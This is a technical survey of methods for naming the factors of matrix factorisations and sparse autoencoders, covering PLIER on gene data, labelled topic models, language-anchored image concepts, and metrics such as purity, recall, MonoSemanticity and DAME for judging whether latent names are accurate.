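Biologists keep lists of genes that take part in the same process or mark the same type of cell. PLIER, short for pathway-level information extractor, uses these gene sets to steer a factorisation of gene activity. The labels therefore describe the genes and not the tissue samples. Zhang, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *MousiPLIER*, give the quantity that PLIER minimises:

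‖Y − ZB‖² + λ<sub>1</sub>‖Z − CU‖² + λ<sub>2</sub>‖B‖² + λ<sub>3</sub>‖U‖<sub>1</sub>

The letters differ from those used so far, and Y is now the data:

| Table | Rows | Columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | genes | samples | measured activity |
| Z | genes | factors | loadings |
| B | factors | samples | amount of each factor |
| C | genes | gene sets | which genes belong to which set |
| U | gene sets | factors | strength of each link |

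The first term is the usual error in rebuilding the data. The second pulls each factor's loadings towards a weighted sum of gene sets. The third keeps the amounts small so that no single factor explains too much. The fourth is the sum of the absolute values in U, which pushes most links to exactly zero. PLIER also requires every entry in Z and U to be zero or positive.

U is the counterpart of the tag block, and a small calculation shows why its columns can have several entries or none. Suppose that a factor's loadings are already fixed, and that a gene set has n genes that belong to no other set. The link that minimises the second and fourth terms is then

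u = max(0, average loading on the set − λ<sub>3</sub>/(2λ<sub>1</sub>n))

With λ<sub>1</sub> = 1, λ<sub>3</sub> = 4 and sets of ten genes, the amount subtracted is 0.2. A factor with average loadings of 0.9 on one set and 0.5 on another gets links of 0.7 and 0.3, so it has two pathways. A factor with averages of 0.15 and 0.10 has none. For that factor, the second term only penalises large loadings, and the factor can still have them if they help enough to rebuild the data. Allowing factors without pathways is useful because real samples contain signals that no listed gene set describes, including technical faults.

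Zhang, Heil and colleagues fitted PLIER to 190,111 mouse samples with 1,003 gene sets and obtained 196 factors. Many of the factors matched no gene set, and the rest matched only a few each. The exact share of matched factors would be little evidence about biology in any case. *PLIERv2* (Subirana-Granés, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original PLIER program adjusted λ<sub>3</sub> during the fit until the share reached a fixed target, such as 70%, so a report that 70% of factors correspond to pathways could just reflect that setting.

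Checks on individual factors are more informative. Factor 41 in the mouse model matched a single gene set, which was for the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In one study of six tissues, striatum samples had clearly higher values of the factor than samples of cortex, cerebellum, liver and two kinds of fat. The fit did not use the tissue labels, so this check could have shown the name to be wrong. But Zhang, Heil and colleagues also found that the factor was higher in adult brains than in embryonic ones, and that it fell with age in microglia, the brain's immune cells, though this decline was only just significant. "Striatum" is therefore an accurate name for the gene set but doesn't cover everything that changes the factor.

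*MultiPLIER* (Taroni, Grayson and colleagues, 2019) trained PLIER on a large public collection of human gene data so that researchers with small studies of rare diseases could reuse its factors. One of the 987 factors matched a pathway of neutrophils, the most common white blood cells. *Projecting genetic associations through gene expression patterns highlights disease etiology* (Pividori, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared this factor with genetic data on 4,091 human traits. Its ten closest traits included neutrophil counts and other white blood cell measurements, but in a regression test it was significantly associated with the number and percentage of basophils, a different kind of white blood cell. The name "neutrophils" is therefore probably close to right, but slightly too narrow.

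### Letting each factor reject its labels

PLIERv2 chooses λ<sub>3</sub> separately for each factor instead of using a fixed target. The program first fits the factors without any gene sets until they settle. It then predicts each factor's loadings from the gene sets, trying 20 penalty strengths for each one and keeping the strength that predicts best for genes left out of the calculation. If no gene set helps, the factor gets no name, and in principle this could happen to every factor. The program then refits the selected links without the penalty. In the example above, this would restore the links of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.5.

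A second check removes all the labels from 10% of the genes before the fit. If a factor represents a gene set, the unlabelled members of the set should have higher loadings on that factor than the other unlabelled genes. The AUC score is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher loading than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The Kaggle model had no test of this kind, which a wrong set of labels would probably fail.

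Subirana-Granés and colleagues compared the two versions on 17,382 human samples from 54 tissue types, with 500 factors in each model. PLIERv2 had more factors with AUCs above 0.8 and above 0.9. Its factors also separated the tissues significantly better, and some had more fitting names. The best factor for testis was linked to a gene set for kidney cells in the old model and to sperm-producing cells in the new one. For fat tissue, the link changed from fibroblasts to fat cells.

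The tissue comparison used the best of the 500 factors for each tissue, so it shows that the model contains a good testis factor, but that factor might also be high in another tissue. The new version is also faster, taking 0.64 hours instead of 26.4 on these samples. In 72 hours, it finished a collection of about 600,000 samples that the old version could not process.

### Thesaurus categories in word embeddings

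PLIER learns which labels match each factor during training. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) instead assigns one label to each dimension before training. It pairs each of the 300 dimensions of a GloVe embedding with a different group of related words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as JUDGMENT, WARFARE or FOOD.

To GloVe's usual error, Şenel and colleagues add a penalty for every word that belongs to a group. If x is the word's value on its group's dimension, the penalty is proportional to

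g(x) = ½e<sup>−2x</sup> if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

The penalty is about 3.69 at −1, 0.5 at 0, and 0.05 at 2, so it pushes low values up strongly and has little effect on values that are already high. It applies only to a word's own dimension and does not prevent unrelated words from scoring high there too.

Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words were in any group, and the penalty acted directly on less than 0.05% of the numbers in the embedding. It also affected other words indirectly, because GloVe gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. For example, the values of "committee" and "academy" increased on the JUDGMENT dimension, and those of "guerrilla" and "insurgency" increased on WARFARE, although none of these words was in the corresponding group.

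Şenel and colleagues compared the result with ordinary GloVe and with two simpler ways of naming the dimensions. One replaced each dimension with a word's similarity to the average vector of a thesaurus group. The other used similarity to 300 randomly chosen words:

| Measure | GloVe | Thesaurus penalty | Group averages | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, at least 5 words | 29.23 | 65.19 | 64.95 | 47.62 |
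| Interpretability, at least 10 words | 19.22 | 45.87 | 54.02 | 33.83 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.252 | 0.115 |
| Analogies about meaning, % correct | 78.94 | 79.96 | 12.35 | 2.84 |
| Analogies about grammar, % correct | 64.12 | 63.52 | 19.70 | 4.42 |

The group averages were about as interpretable as the penalised dimensions, and more so on the stricter measure, but they ruined the embedding for other uses because they change the basis after the fit, much as inverting the tag block does. Such a change can leave the product of the two tables intact, but similarity and analogy tests use only the word vectors, and any change of basis other than a rotation distorts the angles between them. The penalty avoids this because GloVe can adjust all its vectors while the dimensions are being tied to names. A stronger penalty would have gained little, since interpretability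 levelled off while performance on grammatical analogies fell.

The interpretability score is lenient. It uses the 110 word categories from Şenel and colleagues' earlier study, which are independent of the thesaurus. In a test for a group of five words, a dimension scores 100% if five of its top 25 words belong to the category, even if the other 20 concern something else. The score also uses whichever category fits best, so a dimension assigned to WARFARE could score well by representing food. Even 300 random words raised the score from 29 to 48.

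Şenel and colleagues also gave five people a word intrusion test. Each question showed four words with high values on a dimension and one with a low value, and the person had to pick out the odd one. People chose correctly about 28% of the time for GloVe and 71% with the penalty, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the high-scoring words belong together, but the participants did not have to judge whether the assigned name suited those words.

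The top words in the TASTE dimension, for example, include "taste", "aesthetic" and "elegance", but also "Kraków", "Warsaw" and "Katarzyna". The thesaurus group evidently used "polish" in the sense of refinement, but the training text also used it for the nationality. Once the penalty had raised "polish", GloVe's ordinary training also raised words related to Poland, which made the factor polysemantic. Şenel and colleagues found this case by looking for poor dimensions, and most of the dimensions they inspected were better.

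### One topic for each tag

Labeled LDA replaces the penalty with a rule. It is a version of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a common topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each word as a product of one of them. Ramage, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Labeled LDA*, create exactly one topic for each tag and let a document use only the topics of its own tags. The model assumes that documents arise as follows:

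1. Each tag gets a list of word probabilities.
2. Each document gets a set of tags.
3. The document divides its words among those tags in some proportion.
4. For each word, the document picks one of its tags according to the proportions, then picks a word from that tag's list.

In factorisation terms, the rule puts a zero in X wherever a document lacks a tag. Training then infers which of the document's tags produced each word. Suppose a web page has the tags "design" and "programming", and "client" has a probability of 0.001 under design and 0.002 under programming. If 80% of the page is about design and the rest is about programming, the two explanations have weights of 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004, so "client" probably belongs to design on this page. Ramage and colleagues describe a real page where this happened to nearly every word in a passage about building a website.

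The rule treats a missing tag as proof that the topic is absent, whereas Chen and Veloso treat it as unknown. If someone forgets to add the "baking" tag to a page about baking, the model has to assign the words "dough" and "oven" to the topics of the page's other tags. The rule also can't separate two tags that always occur together. Swapping their word lists would leave the fit unchanged, so each list would get its name by chance.

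Ramage and colleagues tested Labeled LDA on 4,000 web pages from the bookmarking site del.icio.us, using 20 tags. Nearly 90% of the pages had more than one tag. Ordinary LDA with 20 topics produced several topics for each of the common tags "web", "culture", "computer", "reference" and "politics", but none that aligned with rarer ones such as "grammar" and "java". Labeled LDA has a topic for every tag by construction, so it is more useful to check whether those topics contain the right words.

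In one test, Labeled LDA and support vector machines (SVMs), standard classifiers trained separately for each tag, had to select the 15-word extract that best represented a given tag on a given page. Human judges preferred Labeled LDA's extract in 72 of 149 comparisons and the SVMs' in 21, and chose neither in the rest. For the tag "grammar" on a page about a writing guide, Labeled LDA selected a passage that mentioned "the rules of usage", while the SVM selected one that described the guide as a classic reference book.

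In another test, Ramage and colleagues hid all the tags of 20% of the pages and predicted them from the text. With no tags to restrict it, the model could use any topic. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted tags that are right with the share of true tags that the model finds. Labeled LDA scored 52.1% against 39.3% for the SVMs when common tags counted for more, and 39.9% against 39.0% when all tags counted equally. On eight collections from the Yahoo directory, where most documents had only one label, it never beat the SVMs on the first measure but beat them five times on the second. The names therefore carry information about new pages, especially when pages have several distinct tags.

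### Topics with the right tag and the wrong words

A topic can belong to the right documents and still have uninformative top words. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Labeled LDA in *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling*. On scientific abstracts, Labeled LDA's top words for "biochemistry" were "cell", "study", "use", "human" and "result". The rule controls which documents contribute to a topic, but it doesn't require the topic's words to be rare elsewhere.

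Their successor model, LGNTM, replaces the rule with a penalty that encourages each document to use the topic of its label. It also has a separate list for common background words, gives more weight to rare words, and penalises topics that resemble one another. Its words for "biochemistry" were "gene", "metabolic", "cell", "mutation" and "dna". These are the results for seven broad fields of science:

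| Measure | Labeled LDA | LGNTM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with their own main topic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distinctness of the word lists | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Word intrusion test | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Correct label identified from the words | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Chosen as the best description of the label | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Retrieval of the label's documents | 0.650 | 0.611 |

GPT-5.1, a language model, was the judge in the intrusion, identification and preference tests. Both models match labels to topics perfectly (first row), so that match can't explain the differences in the rows below. The judge could identify the label from four options for most of Labeled LDA's lists, and these lists were slightly better than the other model's for retrieving the label's documents. But they shared so many general words that the judge could rarely find the intruder.

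The comparison puts Labeled LDA at a disadvantage because each abstract has only one label at each level. Ramage and colleagues had already noted that with one label per document, the model simply counts the words in each label's documents, because no other label can account for them. "Study" will then rank high in almost every field. Having several labels per document reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the del.icio.us pages, the top words for "religion" included "comment" and "reply" as well as "god" and "bible". Adding a shared background topic did not improve Ramage and colleagues' results.

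Zheng and colleagues also ran the kind of shuffled control that the tag block needed. They asked a language model to sort documents into the seven fields and varied how the prompt described those fields. The model's F1 score was 0.55 with only the field names, 0.69 with LGNTM's words added, and 0.40 with the same words under the wrong fields. The improvement therefore depends on which words go with which name. On medical abstracts, the corresponding scores were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.53.

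Label errors are harder to detect when the rule is strict. Nanni and Ruiz Fabo (2016), in *Entities as topic labels*, used software to attach five labels from an online encyclopedia to the European Parliament speeches of each of 125 parties. Labeled LDA then described the French Greens as 47% "consumer", 34% "genetically modified organism" and 14% "development aid". The software had misread the word "development", and the right label was probably "sustainable development". Labeled LDA can give a wrong label a small share of a document but cannot replace it with the right one.

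The same experiment had 300 labels for 125 documents, and each label occurred on only about two documents on average. The Basque Nationalist Party had the labels "Basque Country", "Basque people", "Spain", "nationalism" and "terrorism", but the model put all the party's speeches under "Basque people". If "Basque Country" occurred on no other party, the data gave no reason to choose "Basque people" over it. The result is easy to read, but part of it may be arbitrary.

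### Fixing one table in advance

Labeled LDA fixes only the zeros in X and still learns how much of each permitted topic a document contains. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the whole table. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains an image classifier without retraining it, whereas concept bottleneck models build named concepts into a newly trained classifier.

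For each class of image, such as cats, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, like "pointy ears" and "whiskers". A filter removes phrases that contain the class name or nearly repeat one another. LAD then divides each image into a grid, typically seven by seven, and draws a red circle on one square at a time. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores how well each circled image fits each phrase. These scores form a table S with a row for every square of every image and a column for every phrase.

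The classifier also represents each square internally as a list of numbers, and these lists form the data table A. LAD looks for the nonnegative table W that minimises

½‖A − SW'‖²

Each column of W is the pattern of classifier activity that goes with one phrase. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation would learn both S and W and leave their columns unnamed. Here the columns of S are named from the start and only W is learned, which also makes the calculation fast. It took 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 for FACE, a rival method, although proposing the phrases added about 15 seconds.

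Akash and colleagues tested whether the named concepts matter to the classifier's decisions. The insertion score is high if adding back the most important concepts quickly restores the classifier's performance, and the deletion score is high if removing them quickly damages it. FACE learns both tables and also requires the rebuilt data to give the same predictions as the original, but its factors have no names:

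| Images | LAD insertion | FACE insertion | LAD deletion | FACE deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Places365, 364 classes | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| Photographs of diseased retinas | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |

On everyday images, FACE did better at deletion, probably because it can also use influential patterns that have no name. Akash and colleagues accept LAD's weaker result in exchange for named concepts. A longer list of phrases narrows the gap. With 50 phrases per class, LAD's deletion score on ImageNet was 0.953, but a reader then has twice as many concepts to consider.

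Akash and colleagues also ran LAD without its anchor, learning S from the classifier's activity instead of fixing it. The rebuilt data still gave the same predictions, and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language scores help determine which patterns the method finds. This is a stronger result than the identity tag block, because the deletion score depends on the classifier and could have stayed the same. But FACE reached 0.939 without language, so names are not necessary for a high score.

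The scores also can't show that the names are correct. Swapping the headings "pointy ears" and "whiskers" in S would leave the fit and both scores unchanged. A better control would compute S for cats from phrases about guitars. If the deletion score fell, the content of the phrases would matter; otherwise, any fixed set of maps would do.

For new images, LAD keeps W fixed and chooses the nonnegative amounts that best rebuild the classifier's activity, without using CLIP's scores. This ensures that the explanation reflects what the classifier computes, but the amounts can diverge from the language scores that gave the concepts their names.

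For example, suppose there is only one concept, "whiskers", and two squares. CLIP gives both squares a score of 1 for it, and the classifier's activity is (4, 0) on the first square and (0, 2) on the second. The best pattern for "whiskers" is the average, (2, 1). If we keep this pattern fixed and estimate the amounts again, the first square gets (4 × 2 + 0 × 1)/5 = 1.6 and the second gets (0 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.4. The first square now has four times as much "whiskers" as the second, even though CLIP scored them equally.

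Akash and colleagues observed a change of this kind in real images. The concepts' scores were fairly uniform before the fit and spread out afterwards, which they interpret as the classifier's own evidence correcting CLIP's biases. That may be right, but the scores would also spread out if a column had drifted from its phrase to some other pattern. In their examples, the concept "maple neck" does fall on the guitar's neck in image after image, while FACE's leading factor moves between parts. Researchers could test how often the names hold by having people mark the whiskers and guitar necks in a large set of new images, then measuring how well the re-estimated amounts match the marks.

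## How well do factors learned without labels match named concepts?

Most of the methods in the last section begin with a list of names. An SAE trained on a recommender's factors or a language model's activity has no such list, so researchers name its latents afterwards and then have to check the names. There are at least four things to check, and none of the usual scores covers all four. A latent is coherent if the items with high values belong together, and it has high recall if it finds most of the items its concept applies to. Researchers also need to check whether the name is right and whether changing the latent changes what the model does.

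### Finding the odd word out

The word intrusion test that Şenel and colleagues used on word embeddings comes from research on topic models. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that is improbable there but probable in another topic. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

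Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia, and eight people tried to pick the intruder, the word that didn't belong, from each set of words. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen text best, but people found its topics the least coherent. The test may be partly responsible, because this model allows topics to occur together, so the intruder may come from a closely related topic. In another model, one political topic scored badly because most people chose "taxis", which was among the topic's own top words.

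A companion test, topic intrusion, checks the other table, X. People read the title and opening of a document and pick which of four topics doesn't belong, where the model assigned the other three to the document. A topic can fail this test even if its words are coherent, because the model may assign it to the wrong documents.

Topics learned without guidance do worse on word intrusion tests than topics that people have helped to shape. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019), people spotted the intruding word more often in guided topics, even when a different user had done the guiding.

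Neither intrusion test involves a name. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) treats coherence as a reader's sense that a set of words points to an identifiable category, and two readers can recognise the same category but name it differently. The word test also covers very few words, so a topic still scores perfectly if "loan", "mortgage" and "bank" come straight after the five animals, even though it is polysemantic. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) introduces a task in which people decide whether a set of words came from one topic or a mixture of two. The task was designed to measure how distinct topics are, but it could also be used on a single factor by combining its top words with words from further down its list.

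### The purity of the top items

When items already have tags, a program can check how well a latent matches its name. The purity of a latent is the share of its top K items that carry the tag it is named after. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, measured purity for SAEs trained on two recommenders: an ordinary matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which uses a small neural network to combine a user's numbers with an item's. They rewrote 20 factors as 22 latents on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and 100 factors as 70 latents on listening records from the music site Last.FM. They trained the SAEs to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as its vectors. The language model GPT-4.5 then read each latent's top items and named the latent if the items had a consistent theme.

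These are some of the purities:

| Concept | Factorisation, top 10 | Factorisation, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Action | 0.90 | 0.60 | no latent | no latent |
| 1990s action | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Animation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1980s comedy | no latent | no latent | 1.00 | 0.86 |
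| Country music | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the matrix factorisation, the top 50 films for the horror latent were all horror films, but only 26 of the top 50 for the crime latent were crime films, and only 24 of the top 50 for the animation latent were animated. NCF had no latent for adventure films. For music, the matrix factorisation had no latent for emo, and NCF had none for trance or reggae. Each recommender also had a latent for popularity, which is a clear concept but not a genre.

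These results are good for latents learned without tags, but the evaluation method favours high scores. GPT-4.5 named each latent based on its top items, and purity measures how well the name fits those items. The published table includes only concepts that have a latent in at least one recommender, so it would omit any genre that both missed. For the matrix factorisation on Last.FM, the table lists only nine styles and popularity, which leaves most of the 70 latents unaccounted for. Some values, such as 0.95 for the top ten artists of a hardcore music latent, can't be simple shares, so they may be averages over several latents.

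Arviv and colleagues attribute some of the lower purities to incomplete tags. They report that NCF's crime latent also picks out films with crime themes but no crime tag. To test this fairly, someone would have to judge the untagged films without knowing which latent had selected them.

### Base rates and missed items

Purity means little without the concept's base rate, which is the share of all items that carry the tag. Suppose that a catalogue of 1,000 films contains 400 dramas and 30 animated films:

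| | Drama latent | Animation latent |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged films in the top 50 | 32 | 24 |
| Purity | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Purity divided by base rate | 1.6 | 16 |
| Share of all tagged films found in the top 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The drama latent has higher purity than the animation latent, but 50 films picked at random would include about 20 dramas and only one or two animated films, so the animation latent is a much better match for its tag. Arviv and colleagues don't report base rates, so we can't tell whether 0.52 for crime is a better result than 0.48 for animation.

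The last row shows recall, which purity doesn't measure. If a catalogue has 300 horror films, a latent's top 50 can contain at most a sixth of them. If those 50 are all slasher films, the latent's purity for "horror" is 1.00, even if it is inactive on every ghost story. For rare concepts, purity can instead understate how well a latent matches. If only 30 artists in a catalogue play country music, purity at 50 can't exceed 0.60, however good the latent is. This might be why the country latent's purity falls so steeply.

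Purity also favours names that are too broad. NCF had no latent for action films in general, but it had one for action films of the 1990s, with a purity of 0.98. Every 1990s action film is an action film, so this latent's purity for "action" must be at least 0.98. "Action" is a worse name only if the latent misses action films from other decades, which purity doesn't measure.

Arviv and colleagues give some evidence about films outside the top 50. For the children's and horror genres in NCF, they averaged each latent's activity over all films in the genre, and one latent stood out sharply in each case. For two latents in the matrix factorisation, they compared the averages across genres, and one genre stood out sharply for each latent. This makes it less likely that the names fit only the top films. However, a few very high values can produce a high average, so the average doesn't measure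 recall.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured recall directly for language models. They used HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts have described words and phrases with a fixed set of basic concepts, and they kept the 2,135 concepts that applied to at least two entries. For each concept, they compared the entries it applies to with the entries that activate a latent. Precision is the share of the latent's entries that belong to the concept, so it resembles purity but covers everything that activates the latent. They combined precision P and recall R into an F1 score:

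F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

Hu and colleagues searched every layer of three language models for the latent that best matched each concept. A single latent recovered the concept almost completely in only about 1% of cases. Most concepts needed more than six latents, and combining latents helped mainly by raising recall. The size of the SAEs probably contributed to the poor single-latent matches. Each had more than 140,000 latents, while HowNet has about 123,000 entries, so many of the latents were bound to be narrow. Smaller SAEs might match more of the broad concepts.

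### Average similarity

Another way to measure coherence is to check whether the items that activate a latent resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this for images with their MonoSemanticity score. A separate image-recognition network turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity s<sub>nm</sub> measures how alike images n and m are. The latent's activity on each image is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of the two activities:

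MS = Σ a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>s<sub>nm</sub> / Σ a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>

Suppose we have three photographs, two of koalas and one of a guitar. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the guitar photograph. A latent with an activity of 1 on both koalas and 0 on the guitar scores 0.9, because only the koala pair counts. A latent with an activity of 1 on every photograph gets a score of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37.

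The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which must be a misprint. The printed formula would give the koala latent a score of 0.9/3 = 0.30, lower than the mixed latent's. With this formula, a latent active on only a few images could never score close to 1, yet the paper reports such scores.

Pach and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. They showed people the 16 top images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions with three answers each, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, barely better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The study doesn't test whether the neurons match named concepts, because nobody had to name what the images showed.

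### A clear name with a low score

Alfasi and colleagues applied this score to their fashion recommender, and the scores did not match the names. They had trained a nested SAE, in which the early latents must give a rough reconstruction without the later ones. Its 50 latents scored between about 0.075 and 0.201. Latent N3 had one of the lowest scores, 0.076, although a language model had given it a clear label, "women's apparel".

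The disagreement is possible because the score depends on how similarity is measured. Alfasi and colleagues compared products by the vectors the recommender had learned from customers' ratings. An evening dress and a running top are both women's apparel, but they may appeal to different customers and so have very different vectors. N3 could therefore stand for one concept whose products appeal to different customers, or it could be a loose mixture of products that happen to be for women. It is also hard to know whether 0.2 is a high score for this recommender without the average similarity of randomly chosen products.

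The label is weak evidence too. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each latent from the titles and categories of its 25 top products. It was instructed to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable broad theme, and to add a more specific subtype if a label resembled an earlier one. These instructions encouraged it to name every latent and to make similar latents look distinct. About 53% of the recommender's suggestions were women's products. If the catalogue is similar, a latent unrelated to gender would also have many women's products near the top. The paper is inconsistent about N3, since it also describes latents 0 to 21 as having only broad labels with no consistent subcategory.

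### Scoring without labels or an outside network

The choice of image network can change a MonoSemanticity score considerably. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A latent active on random images would therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP. When they scored the same SAEs with all three networks, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

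Their alternative, the Tversky score, needs neither an outside network nor the concept labels that an earlier score by Härle and colleagues requires. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is

T = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

Here A ∩ B contains the latents active on both images, and A \ B contains those active only on the first. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so T is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. If two bird photographs share latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and each also has one latent of its own, T is 3/5 = 0.6. A latent's score is the average of T over pairs of images on which it is active.

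The Tversky score relies on the idea that a concept usually appears in a consistent context. A latent for wings will mostly be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while one that mixes islands with musical instruments won't be active alongside such a consistent set. In an SAE on DINOv3, a latent of the second kind had a Tversky score of 0.12, and one that mixed animals, textures, boats and food had a score of 0.05. Both had MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3, but the more mixed latent scored slightly higher.

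But some concepts have no consistent context. A latent for the colour red would be active on apples, fire engines and sunsets, so it would score badly even though it stands for one concept. A latent that responded to both wings and beaks would score well, because the two usually appear together. The score therefore measures how consistent a latent's contexts are, which is related to monosemanticity but not the same.

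The score also depends on how many latents are active at once. Any two images in the comparison share at least the latent being scored, so if each image has ten active latents, T is at least 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127, or less than 0.01. The TopK SAEs with ten active latents scored higher in the experiments, and their higher minimum may explain part of the difference.

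Filus and Pokuciński then tested whether the score predicts anything useful. They trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. Accuracy tended to fall more for SAEs with higher average scores. With four latents removed from SAEs trained on CLIP, the score's correlation with the fall in accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. The MonoSemanticity score did better for BLIP2, at 0.75 against 0.62, and the two were nearly equal for DINOv3. Some of the correlation could be due to the number of active latents, since the comparisons included SAEs with 10, 32 and 64. When fewer are active, each one may matter more to the classifier, which would also make accuracy fall further.

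### Testing a description

To test an automatically generated description of an SAE latent, a judge, usually a language model, uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new texts. Zhang and Wang explain how this test can fail when the texts are badly chosen. They imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of words. If we test its description on 100 random words, there is a 99% chance that the latent is inactive on all of them. A judge told only about Socrates would then correctly predict no activity every time, and we would not notice that the description leaves out Los Angeles.

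Zhang and Wang's own method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), gives the judge three texts, one each with low, medium and high activity, and asks it to rank them by activity using only the description. The score is the share of questions with a perfect ranking, so guessing scores about 17%. They checked the method on 80 artificial latents by comparing each correct description with one that reversed high and medium activity. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents. A test based on predicting the level of activity did so for 67, and tests based only on predicting whether the latent is active did so for at most 22.

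DAME also corrects for the usual practice of averaging such scores over latents, which gives every latent equal weight however active it is. Suppose that 10 of an SAE's 100 latents account for half of its activity. Their descriptions score 0.4 on average, and those of the other 90 score 0.7. The plain average is 0.67, but weighting the latents by their activity gives 0.55. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activity, and sample from each quarter of the ranking.

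They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. The judge ranked the texts perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The average gap is small, but the dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was more than five percentage points for TopK SAEs and a close variant, while two other types showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where they needed no judge. Suvorikova and colleagues, by contrast, found that highly active latents are more likely to reappear in another training run, so latents that are easier to find again can still be harder to describe.

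The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical SAE, a latent in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one redundant pair, from an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. But adding either latent's direction to the model's activity made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. A description based on when these latents are active would suggest two concepts, although their effects on the model's output are much the same.

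DAME doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Zhang and Wang repeated part of the analysis with different language models writing and judging the descriptions, and the gap remained. They still expect comparisons between latents to be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Changing a latent

These scores don't measure whether the recommender or language model uses a latent. Researchers test this by changing the latent and checking how the model's output changes. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then showed LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem became more about pencils until it mentioned nothing else.

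They also tested 1,000 latents by turning up one at a time and asking LLaVA to describe the white image in a single word. The average similarity between LLaVA's answer and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Images and their correct class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs averaged 0.185. This is good evidence that many latents affect the output in the expected direction. It doesn't test the latents' names, because the answers were compared with images.

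The effect in the fashion recommender was much weaker. Alfasi and colleagues picked six latents with labels for women's products, including N3, and multiplied their values by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users. These were the average results for each user's top 50 recommendations:

| | Women's products | Men's products | Recommendations unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.53 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Six latents turned up | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
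| Six latents turned down | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

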